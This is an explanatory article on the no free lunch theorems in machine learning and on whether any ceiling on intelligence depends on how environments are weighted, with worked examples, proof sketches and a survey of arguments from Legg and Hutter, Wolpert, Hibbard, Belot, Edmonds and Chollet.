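# No free lunch theorems and whether a ceiling on intelligence depends on the environments chosen

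## How an intelligence score depends on the environments it averages over

According to the no free lunch theorems in the mathematics of machine learning, every method of prediction and every method of search performs equally well on average across all logically possible problems, weighted equally. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known versions in the 1990s. Researchers still disagree about what the theorems mean for intelligence in general, including whether it has a ceiling that no person or machine could pass, and how far above the human level that ceiling would be.

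Defining a highest level of intelligence requires a scale, and IQ is unsuitable. It compares a person's test result with those of a population whose average is set at 100, but some machines might outperform others many thousands of times over, and the comparison group would change with every new product. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) therefore looked for an absolute measure that would apply to a human, a dog or a program alike. Most of the vocabulary below follows theirs.

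### Agents, environments and scores

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is the problem or world the agent faces, and it determines what the agent observes and how much reward it receives. When a dog learns a trick for treats, the dog is the agent, and the trainer with the treats is its environment.

Legg and Hutter give a small example, the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show: 0, 1 or 2. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head shows in half of all rounds, while no heads and two heads show in a quarter each. Always guessing 1 is therefore the best policy, worth 50 cents a round on average. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Guessing 1 now wins only 18% of rounds and guessing 2 wins 81%. The rules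 are the same and so are the players, but the better player in one environment is the worse one in the other. (A player who keeps count of the heads and adapts will do nearly as well as the best fixed guess in both, after some losses at the start. That possibility matters later.)

Even for a single environment, whoever designs the score has to decide how much weight to give early reward relative to late reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. The first agent is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second is ahead by 936 to 900 after 1,000. From here on, "performance" means the single number, between 0 and 1, that an agent receives under the chosen weighting.

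### Learners, optimizers and inductive bias

The theorems concern two specific kinds of agent, learners and optimizers. A learner predicts unseen cases from seen ones. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of a child who learns the concept "car" from examples of cars and other things, without anyone stating a rule. A spam filter does the same with emails that people have already sorted. An optimizer picks points to test in order to find a good value of an unknown function. A baker does this by varying the oven temperature and baking time, tasting each loaf and deciding what to try next.

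A learner needs more than data to make predictions. An ordinary intelligence test might ask which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8, and nearly everyone answers 10. Yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter use this case to show that the usual answer rests on a preference for the simpler rule, since both rules fit the data perfectly. A preference for some continuations of the data over others that fit equally well is called an inductive bias. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that even reading a watch involves one, because a watch that shows one o'clock would look the same if the time were three and the watch were two hours slow.

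"Bias" is a neutral term here. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that logic alone does not connect the cases a learner has seen with those it has not, so any prediction needs some assumption about structure. That assumption can still be wrong for the data at hand. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf remark that someone who fits a straight line to every data set will discover only straight-line relationships, and the straightness will come from the person's assumption rather than the data.

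### The weighted average

An overall score has to combine performances in many environments into one number. The usual way is a weighted average:

score of an agent = sum over all environments of (weight of the environment × performance of the agent in it)

The weights, which are never negative and add up to 1, form the environment distribution. A school grade that counts the exam for 70% and coursework for 30% has the same form, and a higher exam weight favors students who are good at exams. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines the score more generally as an agent's expected performance on a task drawn from a stated distribution, within a stated budget of computing power, memory, samples, time and tools. Legg and Hutter's measure is an instance that gives simpler environments more weight. The uniform average is another instance, which gives the same weight to every logically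 possible function or environment in a finite collection. With infinitely many environments, equal weights cannot add up to 1, so some environments must count for more than others.

An agent's intelligence score can depend heavily on how much weight each environment gets. For example, suppose there are two families of environments, board games and ball games, and three agents. A specializes in board games, B is middling at both, and C specializes in ball games.

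| Agent | Board games | Ball games | Score if board games weigh 0.9 | Score if they weigh 0.5 | Score if they weigh 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.82** | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.50 | **0.82** |

The leader changes from A to B to C across the columns, although the agents stay the same. B leads when the weight on board games is between 0.375 and 0.625. A leads above that range, and C leads below it.

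The column with equal weights averages over only two families of environments, whereas the theorems average uniformly over all possible environments. Performance summed across the two families is 1.0 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.0 for C, so B is better over this small set. No method has such an advantage over the full collection that the theorems consider. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf illustrate this with two curves over the space of all distributions. The curve for a general-purpose method is low and even, the curve for a specialist has a tall peak, and the areas under the two are equal.

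Testing on more tasks makes the estimate of a score more exact but does not remove the score's dependence on the weights. By a theorem in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), averaging accuracy over n independent tasks cuts the error of the estimate by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks leave roughly a tenth of the error of one task. But all hundred come from the same distribution, so a tester who draws nine board games for every ball game will become very sure that A is ahead.

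The score also depends on the choice to average. Majumdar also defines a stricter score, the level that an agent reaches on all but a small share of the tasks. Suppose board games keep their weight of 0.9 and that share is 5%. Ball games make up 10% of the tasks, more than the 5% that can be left out, so A's score falls to 0.1 and B leads with 0.6.

### Three things that "ceiling" can mean

For a given environment distribution, the ceiling is the highest score that any agent could reach. People also use the word for the agent that attains this score, and for the headroom, which is the distance from the human score up to the highest score. To distinguish the three in the example, suppose that A, B and C are the only agents one could build, and that a human performs at 0.7 in board games and 0.2 in ball games.

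| Weight on board games | Highest value | Agent that attains it | Human score | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | A | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | B | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | C | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Changing the weights can alter all three, or only some of them. Between the top and bottom rows, the highest value stays at 0.82, but a different agent attains it and the headroom more than triples. Showing that the highest value is stable therefore doesn't show how far machines could outdo people.

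However, these results depend heavily on the assumption that only three agents are possible. A fourth agent, D, could recognize what sort of game it is in and then play as A or C would. D would perform at 0.9 in both families, so the highest value would be 0.9 under every weighting, and D would always attain it. Only the headroom would still change with the weighting, from 0.25 to 0.45 to 0.65. If agents like D are possible in general, the choice of weights matters much less than the first table suggests.

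Whether D is possible depends in particular on whether an agent can tell the environments apart before it is too late. In the Two Coins Game it can, because a few dozen rounds reveal a heavy bias and lose the agent little reward. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which it cannot. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Each of the first twelve "Yes" answers wins the note, but at the thirteenth the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player. For twelve rounds this game looks the same as a harmless version in which every "Yes" wins. No agent can do best in both, because the best thirteenth answer is "No" in the first game and "Yes" in the harmless one. Which agent is best overall therefore depends on how the two games are weighted, and changing the weights can change the best agent.

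Measuring headroom also requires a human score, which Legg and Hutter do not supply. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but find it hard to know how people would do in complex ones, because so much of the brain is set up for the human senses. Majumdar objects to the phrase "human-level" because people differ in upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them. This objection goes a little too far, since one can get a valid human score by choosing a sample of people, a set of tools and a list of tasks. But that score tells us little about headroom on a different list of tasks.

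### Where the weights could come from

One proposal is to give simple environments more weight than complicated ones, which requires a measure of simplicity. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it by repeating "print 0" a trillion times. A string of a trillion coin tosses, such as 111010110000010..., almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Of the strings of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand can have a program that is more than ten bits shorter than the string.

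A program's length depends on the language of the machine it runs on. The definition therefore fixes a universal machine, which can run every program, as an ordinary laptop could if it never ran out of memory. Changing to another universal machine adds at most the length of a translator program, which is the same number of bits for every string. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. It hardly matters for a string of a trillion digits, but for a short object it can determine which of two rules counts as simpler.

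Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example of how hard it can be to say which rule is simpler. The numbers run from 0 to 18 and then wrap around, like the hours on a clock. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. The rule "every number goes to itself" gives 0. The rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits the same three cases and gives 9. Family size is no reason to prefer the plainer rule, because it is one of 361 straight-line rules on this clock and the cubic is one of 361 rules that begin with x³ − 4x². The second family looks contrived, but not because of its size. Ebtekar and colleagues add that any set of weights amounts to a preference for simplicity in some suitable language.

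The weights could instead be based on experience, favouring environments like those met so far. This runs into the problem of induction, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in 1739 and restated in 1748. For example, people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because past loaves have. The inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls the Uniformity Principle. Pure logic cannot establish the principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Past success cannot establish it either, because an argument from past success already relies on it. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume called this "evidently going in a circle". He attributed the expectation to custom, a habit of mind that serves people well but that no argument supports.

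Ebtekar and colleagues trace the no free lunch theorems back to this problem. Critics of the theorems usually reply first that the real world does not give every possibility the same weight. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, answers that this alone does not help anyone choose a learner, because one must also say which unequal weights hold. Likewise, someone who knows only that the weight on board games is not 0.5 cannot say which of the three agents, A, B or C, is ahead.

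## The no free lunch theorems and the conditions under which they hold

The theorems cover huge collections of functions, but three points are enough to show how they work. Call the points p, q and r, and suppose that a function gives each one a value of 0 or 1. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions, and the uniform average gives each function a weight of 1/8.

An optimizer searching for a 1 must choose the order in which to test the points. A learner receives the values at p and q and must predict the value at r. The table compares two search orders and two learners. Copy predicts that r has the same value as q, and Reverse predicts the opposite.

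| Values at p, q, r | Tests until first 1, order p, q, r | Tests until first 1, order q, r, p | Copy | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

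The two search orders do well on different functions, but their totals are the same. Each finds its first 1 on the first test in four functions, on the second in two and on the third in one, and the remaining function has no 1. Every other order gives the same totals. Copy and Reverse each predict the value at r correctly for four of the eight functions. No learner can do better or worse, because exactly two functions match any given values at p and q, and they differ at r, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other.

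*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) makes this kind of comparison by computer, using complete lists of two-valued functions and searches that differ only in the order of their tests.

### The theorem for learners

The general result for learners appeared in Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. It concerns the off-training-set error, which is a learner's average loss on points that were not in its training data. The loss is usually zero-one loss, meaning that a wrong prediction costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. In the notation of Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, the theorem reads

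E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

Here d is the training data, A and B are any two learners, Φ is the off-training-set error, and E is the expected value when every target function has the same weight.

The proof for noise-free data generalizes the argument about r. Suppose there are k possible labels. Among the functions that agree with the training data, the label at an unseen point can be anything, so each label occurs in exactly 1/k of them. Any prediction there is therefore wrong for a fraction 1 − 1/k of these functions. This is true at every unseen point, so the error averaged over these functions and all unseen points is also 1 − 1/k. With two labels, the average error is 1/2, the same as guessing by coin toss.

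Wolpert's best-known illustration concerns cross-validation, a standard way to choose among learners. It hides part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the candidate that makes the most. Each procedure turns training data into predictions, so each is itself a learner, and the two have the same error on a uniform average. Wolpert admits that it is difficult to produce functions on which anti-cross-validation wins, and that hardly any scientist would choose it. The point is that the preference for cross-validation relies on an assumption about which functions are likely, and that nobody has managed to write this assumption down. (A later theorem extends the tie to methods that learn from experience which method to trust.)

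One condition is the loss function. Wolpert notes that learners can perform differently under quadratic loss, which is the square of the distance between prediction and truth. If the labels 0 and 1 are equally common, a learner with no information about the function has a loss of 0.25 if it always predicts 0.5, and an average loss of 0.5 if it always predicts 0 or 1.

The other condition is that only unseen points count. Suppose there are 1,000 points and the learner has seen 600 of them. If the test covers all 1,000, a learner that memorizes its data and guesses elsewhere is wrong on 20% of the points on average, while one that contradicts its data and guesses elsewhere is wrong on 80%. Wolpert excludes seen points because reproducing old data is usually not what people want from a learner.

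Many mathematical guarantees for learners hold for every target function, but they concern the error over all points, including those in the training set. Wolpert objects that these guarantees fix the function, which nobody knows, and average over possible training sets, although the actual one is known. Turning them into a guarantee about unseen points given the actual data requires an assumption about the distribution of functions. This holds even when the domain is so much larger than the training set that seen points are a tiny part of any test.

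### The theorem for optimizers

The setting of Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, is a finite set X of points and a finite set Y of values. Writing |X| and |Y| for their sizes, there are |Y|^|X| functions. An optimizer is a rule that takes the points tested so far, together with their values, and picks a new point. After m tests it has a sequence of values y₁, …, yₘ. Its performance can be anything that one computes from this sequence, such as the lowest value in it. Theorem 1 states that for any two optimizers a and b, any number of tests m and any sequence of values,

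Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, a) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, b)

where both sums run over all functions f, and P is the probability that the optimizer obtains this sequence on f. For an optimizer that makes no random choices, P is either 1 or 0. Each sum then simply counts the functions that yield the sequence.

Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction on m. For optimizers without random choices, the argument shows that the count is always |Y|^(|X| − m):

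1. Before its first test the optimizer has no information, so it starts at the same point on every function. A function yields y₁ if it has that value at the starting point. Its values at the other |X| − 1 points can be anything, which leaves |Y|^(|X| − 1) functions.
2. Now suppose that |Y|^(|X| − m) functions yield the sequence y₁, …, yₘ. The optimizer has received the same information on all of them, so it has tested the same m points and goes to the same new point next.
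3. These functions agree at the m old points and take every combination of values elsewhere. At the new point, each value therefore occurs in exactly 1/|Y| of them. That leaves |Y|^(|X| − m − 1) functions that also yield the next value yₘ₊₁, whatever that value is.

The count is the same for every optimizer that runs the same number of tests, which proves the theorem. In the three-point example, 2^(3 − 2) = 2 functions should yield a 0 and then a 1. If the optimizer tests the points in the order p, q, r, these functions are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If the order is q, r, p, they are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The theorem also holds for randomized optimizers, because running one is equivalent to choosing a deterministic optimizer at random.

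The result depends mainly on step 3. Across all functions, the values found so far give no information about the next one, so a search can't use them to choose better points. A hill climber, which always moves to the best neighboring point, finds high values no faster on average than a search that always moves downhill. Any search that beats random testing on some functions does worse than it on the others taken together.

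A search can still do well when the no free lunch theorems hold. If there are 100 possible values and plenty of points, each new test has a 1 in 100 chance of returning the highest value. After 459 tests, any search will have found it in about 99% of functions, even if there are billions of points. Finding one particular point is much harder. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that if exactly n of the |X| points are optimal, a search needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) tests on average to find one. With a million points, that is about 500,000 tests if one point is optimal and about 999 if a thousand are.

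Wolpert and Macready also prove that all optimizers perform equally well on functions that change during the search, if one averages over all the ways the functions could change and ignores the first test. This equality can fail when the kind of change is known. For example, if all values move one place to the right after each test, an optimizer that also moves one place to the right receives the same value every time, while other optimizers do not.

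### Performance as fit between method and problems

The same framework covers unequal weights. If P(f) is the probability that f is the function at hand, the probability that optimizer a obtains a given sequence is

P(y₁, …, yₘ | m, a) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, a) × P(f)

This is an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The list P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, a) describes the optimizer's results on each problem f, and it doesn't depend on how common those problems are. That is given by the list P(f), which is the same for every optimizer.

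For example, we can compare two searches by their chance of finding a 1 on the first test. In the order of the table, the list for the search p, q, r is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the list for q, r, p is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Each list contains four 1s, so equal weights of 1/8 give both searches a chance of 1/2. If (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a weight of 0.4 each and (0, 1, 0) has the remaining 0.2, the chance is 0.8 for p, q, r and 0.2 for q, r, p.

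Wolpert and Macready treat each list as an arrow in a space with one axis for every function. For a given sequence of values, the arrows of all optimizers without random choices have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal, which represents the uniform distribution. They therefore lie on a cone around the diagonal. An optimizer does well if its arrow points in roughly the same direction as the arrow for P(f). Their example is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Years of research have produced algorithms that fit the versions that interest researchers, although nobody has written down the distribution of those versions.

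A similar formula holds for learners. If the loss function is symmetric in prediction and truth, the expected loss depends on how well the learner's predictions align with the probabilities of the target functions given the data.

Wolpert insists that the uniform distribution is a tool for proving such results, and that nobody has to believe in it. Someone who has no idea which P(f) is correct might also average uniformly over all possible distributions. By symmetry, each function then has the same average weight, so all optimizers again perform equally well on average.

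### Agents that act on their environment

Optimizers and learners face a fixed function, whereas the agents in Legg and Hutter's measure face an environment that responds to their actions. The tie also holds for these agents, and a small example shows why. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in each of two rounds and receives a reward of 0 or 1 after each round. A deterministic environment specifies a reward for each of the 2 possible first actions and each of the 4 possible pairs of actions, which makes six rewards in all, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible environments.

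Any policy uses one of the two entries for the first round and one of the four entries for the second. The other four entries don't affect its rewards. Each of the reward sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 therefore occurs in 2⁴ = 16 environments, so the average total reward is 1 for every policy. The same argument works for longer games, because the list of past actions grows with every round and the agent never uses the same entry twice. The induction for optimizers then applies, and each new percept (the agent's observation and reward) is drawn independently, with all possibilities equally likely.

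Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a result of this type for finite-state machines. Such a machine has a limited number of states, and its current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. Hibbard assumes that the machine can never return to an earlier state and that all machines with the same number of states have the same weight. Every agent then has the same measured intelligence, which is the plain average of the possible rewards.

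Hibbard's proof pairs machines that are identical except for the reward for one action in one state. An agent reaches that state at most once. Until then, its experience is the same in both machines, so it is equally likely to reach the state and take the action in either. Every possible reward is therefore equally common at every step. The ceiling under these weights is the score that random behavior earns. People would earn that score too, so there is no headroom above human performance.

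The assumption that nothing repeats is essential. Suppose a machine has two buttons, each of which always pays 0 or always pays 1. There are four such machines, and agents play ten rounds on each, with equal weight given to every machine. An agent that always presses the left button earns 5 on average. An agent that starts with the left button and switches if it pays nothing earns 10, 10, 9 and 0 in the four machines, or 7.25 on average, which is the ceiling for this collection. An agent that starts with the left button but leaves any button that pays and stays with any that doesn't averages only 2.75. As with the board games and ball games, equal weights are not enough for a tie. The collection must also be so broad that past rewards carry no information about future ones, whereas here a single press reveals what a button will always pay.

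Hibbard suggests that the physical universe satisfies the no-repeat assumption, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from returning exactly to an earlier state. But people still learn, since new situations resemble old ones. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure of intelligence has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves a related tie between policies for environments that do repeat. It considers environments with n states and m actions in each state, where each action has some probability of leading to each of the other states. A fixed policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ fixed policies. If all transition probabilities are equally likely, each fixed policy is the single best one in an equal share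 of the environments. For example, three states with two actions each give eight fixed policies, and each is best in one eighth of the environments.

The proof starts with an environment where one policy is best, then swaps the effects of the actions on which that policy and another differ, which makes the other policy best. The same swap shows that all fixed policies earn the same reward on average. Harwood and colleagues add that the weights don't need to be uniform, as long as relabeling the actions leaves them unchanged. However, the result only covers policies that never change. An agent that learns how the actions work and adjusts can beat every fixed policy on average, as the switching agent does with the two buttons.

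### Which sets of functions produce a tie

The original theorems average over all functions. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found exactly when optimizers also tie on a smaller set of functions, a result now called the sharpened no free lunch theorem. As Igel and Toussaint state it, all optimizers perform equally on a set of equally weighted functions, for every performance measure and every number of tests, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling which point has which value, in any of its functions, always gives a function that is also in the set.

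If a set of functions is not closed under shuffling, some search orders can do better than others on average. The set that contains only (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with values listed for points p, q and r, is not closed because shuffling also produces (0, 0, 1). The order p, q, r finds the 1 after one test in the first function and two in the second, or 1.5 on average. The order q, r, p needs three tests and one test, or 2 on average, and the order r, p, q needs 2.5 on average. With (0, 0, 1) added to the set, every order takes 2 tests on average.

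Closed sets are easy to count when the functions take only two values, 0 and 1. Shuffling never changes the number of 1s, so on three points the functions fall into four groups, with no 1s, one, two or three. A closed set contains either all of a group or none of it. That gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 closed sets, out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of functions. On eight points there are nine groups and therefore 511 closed sets, out of 2²⁵⁶ − 1. The share of sets that are closed falls from about 6% to about 4 in 10⁷⁵.

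These counts alone don't show that real problems escape the theorem, since nobody picks problems by drawing a set of functions at random. Igel and Toussaint raise this objection themselves and add a separate argument. In most applications some points are neighbors, and people expect a function's values to depend in some way on which points those are. For example, suppose p, q and r lie in a row and values may change by at most 1 between neighbors. The function (0, 1, 2) meets this limit, but the shuffled version (0, 2, 1) doesn't, because it jumps by 2 between p and q. A limit on steepness therefore breaks closure if it rules out the largest jumps. Limits on the number of local minima also break closure.

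Igel and Toussaint also extended the theorem to unequal weights. All optimizers perform equally well on average if and only if any two functions that are shuffled versions of each other have the same weight. If the functions take only the values 0 and 1, the weight may depend only on the number of 1s.

One direction follows from the sharpened theorem. Each group is closed and its functions have equal weights, so all optimizers tie on each group and therefore overall. For the other direction, Igel and Toussaint construct two searches whose results differ whenever the condition fails. In the three-point example, the order p, q, r produces the values 1, 0, 0 only on the function (1, 0, 0), and the order q, r, p produces them only on (0, 1, 0). If these functions have different weights, the two searches have different chances of producing 1, 0, 0, and a performance measure that gives credit only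 for this sequence will rank one search above the other.

A person can therefore know a lot about a problem and still have no reason to prefer one search order over another. For example, someone may know that exactly one of a million boxes contains a prize, but if each box is equally likely to contain it, every search order performs equally well on average.

No free lunch holds for learners only under a stricter condition than for optimizers. Suppose the value at each point is set by a biased coin that gives a 1 nine times in ten. Functions with the same number of 1s are equally likely, so all optimizers perform equally well on average, and each has a 90% chance of finding a 1 on its first test. But a learner that always predicts 1 is right 90% of the time, while one that always predicts 0 is right only 10% of the time.

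According to Igel and Toussaint, a distribution drawn at random has zero probability of exactly meeting their condition for a tie between optimizers. If a distribution fails the condition, that guarantees only that some pair of optimizers differs on some performance measure, not which one is better or by how much. If the distribution is a mixture of 99% uniform and 1% anything else, any two optimizers differ by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ceiling is then at most 0.01 above chance, even though the condition fails.

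### Averages and worst cases

Some "no free lunch" results don't involve an average. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, separates results that depend on how one weights the possible situations from absolute ones, which need no weights. One absolute result, which Belot quotes from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, is that for every learner that sorts things into two classes, there is a task on which it fails but another learner succeeds.

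This result follows from the averaged version. If a learner receives n labeled examples from N equally likely points, at least N − n points remain unseen. On a uniform average over all labelings, the learner gets half of the unseen points wrong, so its average error is at least ½ × (1 − n/N). Its error must be at least that large on some labeling, and another learner that always outputs that labeling makes no errors on it.

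With twice as many points as examples, the error is at least 25%. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 points, it is at least 49.5%. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state the general result that, for any number of examples and any learner, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly but on which the learner's expected error is as close to 50% as one likes. They also explain why this doesn't contradict the proofs that some learners eventually approach the best possible error on every task. Those proofs fix a task and let the number of examples grow without limit, whereas the bad task here depends on the number of examples.

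Belot studies learners that predict each bit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A learner succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. After its last mistake, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so each finite beginning leads to at most one success. The finite beginnings are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so each learner succeeds on at most countably many sequences. Since there are uncountably many infinite sequences, every learner fails on far more of them than it succeeds on.

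The outcome is similar if the learner may keep making mistakes, as long as the share of mistakes shrinks to zero. The learner then succeeds on uncountably many sequences too, but they form a meagre set. Belot explains this with a game in which two players take turns adding bits to a sequence. A set is meagre if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it.

Belot also quotes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about learning machines that follow a program. For any such machine, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the machine predicts. The machine is wrong every time, although a program can generate the sequence. A new machine can continue this sequence whenever the bits so far match it, and otherwise predict as the old machine would. It learns everything the old machine could learn, plus this sequence. Putnam concluded that "there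 cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

Whether these results rule out a ceiling depends on how one ranks machines. If one ranks them by the set of sequences they can learn, Putnam's argument shows that there is no top machine, because another machine can always learn the same sequences and one more. A weighted score can still have a maximum, even though every learner fails on some sequences. The score can also be high when success is rare in Belot's sense, because a distribution can put all its weight on the sequences that a particular learner masters, which gives that learner a perfect score.

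### What the theorems leave out

The theorems compare optimizers by the number of tests they run, not by computing time. Wolpert and Macready state that measures based on clock time are outside the theorems' scope. Two optimizers may need the same number of tests on average even if one takes a second to choose each test and the other takes a year.

The theorems also count only tests of new points. Many practical algorithms don't record which points they have tested, so they test some repeatedly, which wastes effort. If only one of three points has the value 1, a search that picks a point at random each time, with repeats, needs 3 tests on average to find it, compared with 2 for any search that never repeats. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) places such algorithms outside the theorem because revisits destroy the closure under permutation that it requires. Repeats can also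 be useful when results are random. If a slot machine pays a random amount each time, playing it again gives a better estimate of its average payout, and the tie between algorithms need not hold.

Two methods with equal averages can still differ in how often, and by how much, each beats the other. In the table at the start, the order q, r, p is faster than p, q, r on three functions, by one test each time. The order p, q, r is faster on only two functions, but on one of them it saves two tests. Someone who mainly wants to avoid falling far behind a rival would therefore choose p, q, r. Wolpert and Macready call this difference a head-to-head minimax distinction and say that nobody knows how common such cases are. Wolpert speculates that they might one day justify cross-validation.

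Self-play is a more substantial exception. A program plays training games, picks a strategy as its "champion", and then faces an opponent who knows the best reply to it. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (Wolpert and Macready, 2005) proved that some methods are better than others for self-play, even when performance is averaged uniformly over all games.

The example has two moves, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of ½ or 1, which gives 16 possible games. Each move is judged by its payoff against the worst reply. Suppose the training games show a payoff of ½ for one reply to move 1 and 1 for one reply to move 2. Move 1 then guarantees only ½, while move 2 guarantees ½ or 1, depending on the untested reply, for an average of ¾. A program that picks move 2 therefore does better on average than one that picks move 1, although both have seen the same training games.

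The theorem for optimizers doesn't apply because the final score depends on more than the values found in training. The program can choose a move that it has already partly tested and use what it learned about that move. The choice of training games also matters. If each move has many possible replies and all payoffs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, testing every reply to a single move raises the guaranteed payoff by about 37% on average compared with no training. Spreading the same number of tests over many moves, with one reply each, barely raises it.

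Wolpert and Macready find that the no free lunch theorems still hold in typical biological coevolution, where species adapt to one another but nobody selects a champion for a final match. Their result assumes that the same combination of strategies and population sizes never occurs twice.

All these results concern finite sets of points and values, and mathematicians disagree about whether they extend to continuous domains, such as all real numbers between 0 and 1. Auger and Teytaud proved that, under a standard definition of a random function, search algorithms do not all tie on average on a continuous domain. Rowe, Vose and Wright restated the theorem as a fact about symmetries between functions, without probabilities, and in that form it covers domains of any size. The two results are compatible because a symmetry can exist even where no suitable probability distribution does. The version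 with probabilities is more relevant to an intelligence score, which is a weighted average. But digital computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so the finite theorems cover any search they run.

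## The view that no intelligence is general, only suited to some tasks

Several researchers conclude that no intelligence is general, based partly on the theorems and partly on the limits of the human mind. On their view, people, animals and machines are each suited to some range of tasks, and calling one more intelligent than another makes sense only within such a range. There would then be no highest possible intelligence, only a highest score on a given set of tasks.

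### Edmonds's argument from the theorems

In *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) present the version of this view that relies most on the no free lunch theorems. They argue that computing has an ideal device, a universal machine that can run every program, but that learning has no equivalent. By the theorems, a learner can outperform others only by using prior knowledge about the situations it will face, and that knowledge helps in some situations but not in others. Since intelligence involves learning, they conclude that it cannot be general either.

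Edmonds and Gershenson also argue that a system that reasons about its own methods, learns how to learn, or carries a long list of special cases is still just another algorithm, so it will have "blind spots" where a different and perhaps simpler algorithm does better. Rats can outdo people at finding their way through mazes. People are good at living in groups that share knowledge and habits. The Turing Test measures this same ability, since a machine passes it by conversing like a person. Edmonds and Gershenson therefore reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale with humans at the top.

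They are right about the blind spots, which follow even from the absolute results that use no weights. But the theorems don't show whether the blind spots contain tasks that will ever come up. Agent D plays both board games and ball games as well as the specialists. It may be hopeless at card games, but if only board games and ball games count, it still ranks first under every weighting of the two. The fact that no learner is best everywhere implies that intelligence is not a scale only if no limited collection of tasks deserves more weight than the rest. Legg and Hutter, whose own weights are unequal, rejected an earlier version of Edmonds's argument in 2007.

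### How far human abilities reach

The AI researcher François Chollet drew a similar conclusion from the theorems in a 2017 essay, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes in a reply. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet 2019) defends a more careful position that distinguishes three collections of tasks. The theorems concern the largest collection, every logically possible task. The tasks that someone could tackle in this universe are a much smaller collection, because the laws of physics make the universe a specialized environment. The tasks within human experience are a smaller collection still. Chollet uses "generality" for the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks of the human kind, and "universality" for the same ability across everything one could tackle in the universe. People have generality, but Chollet sees no reason to think that they have universality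 or that AI researchers should aim for it.

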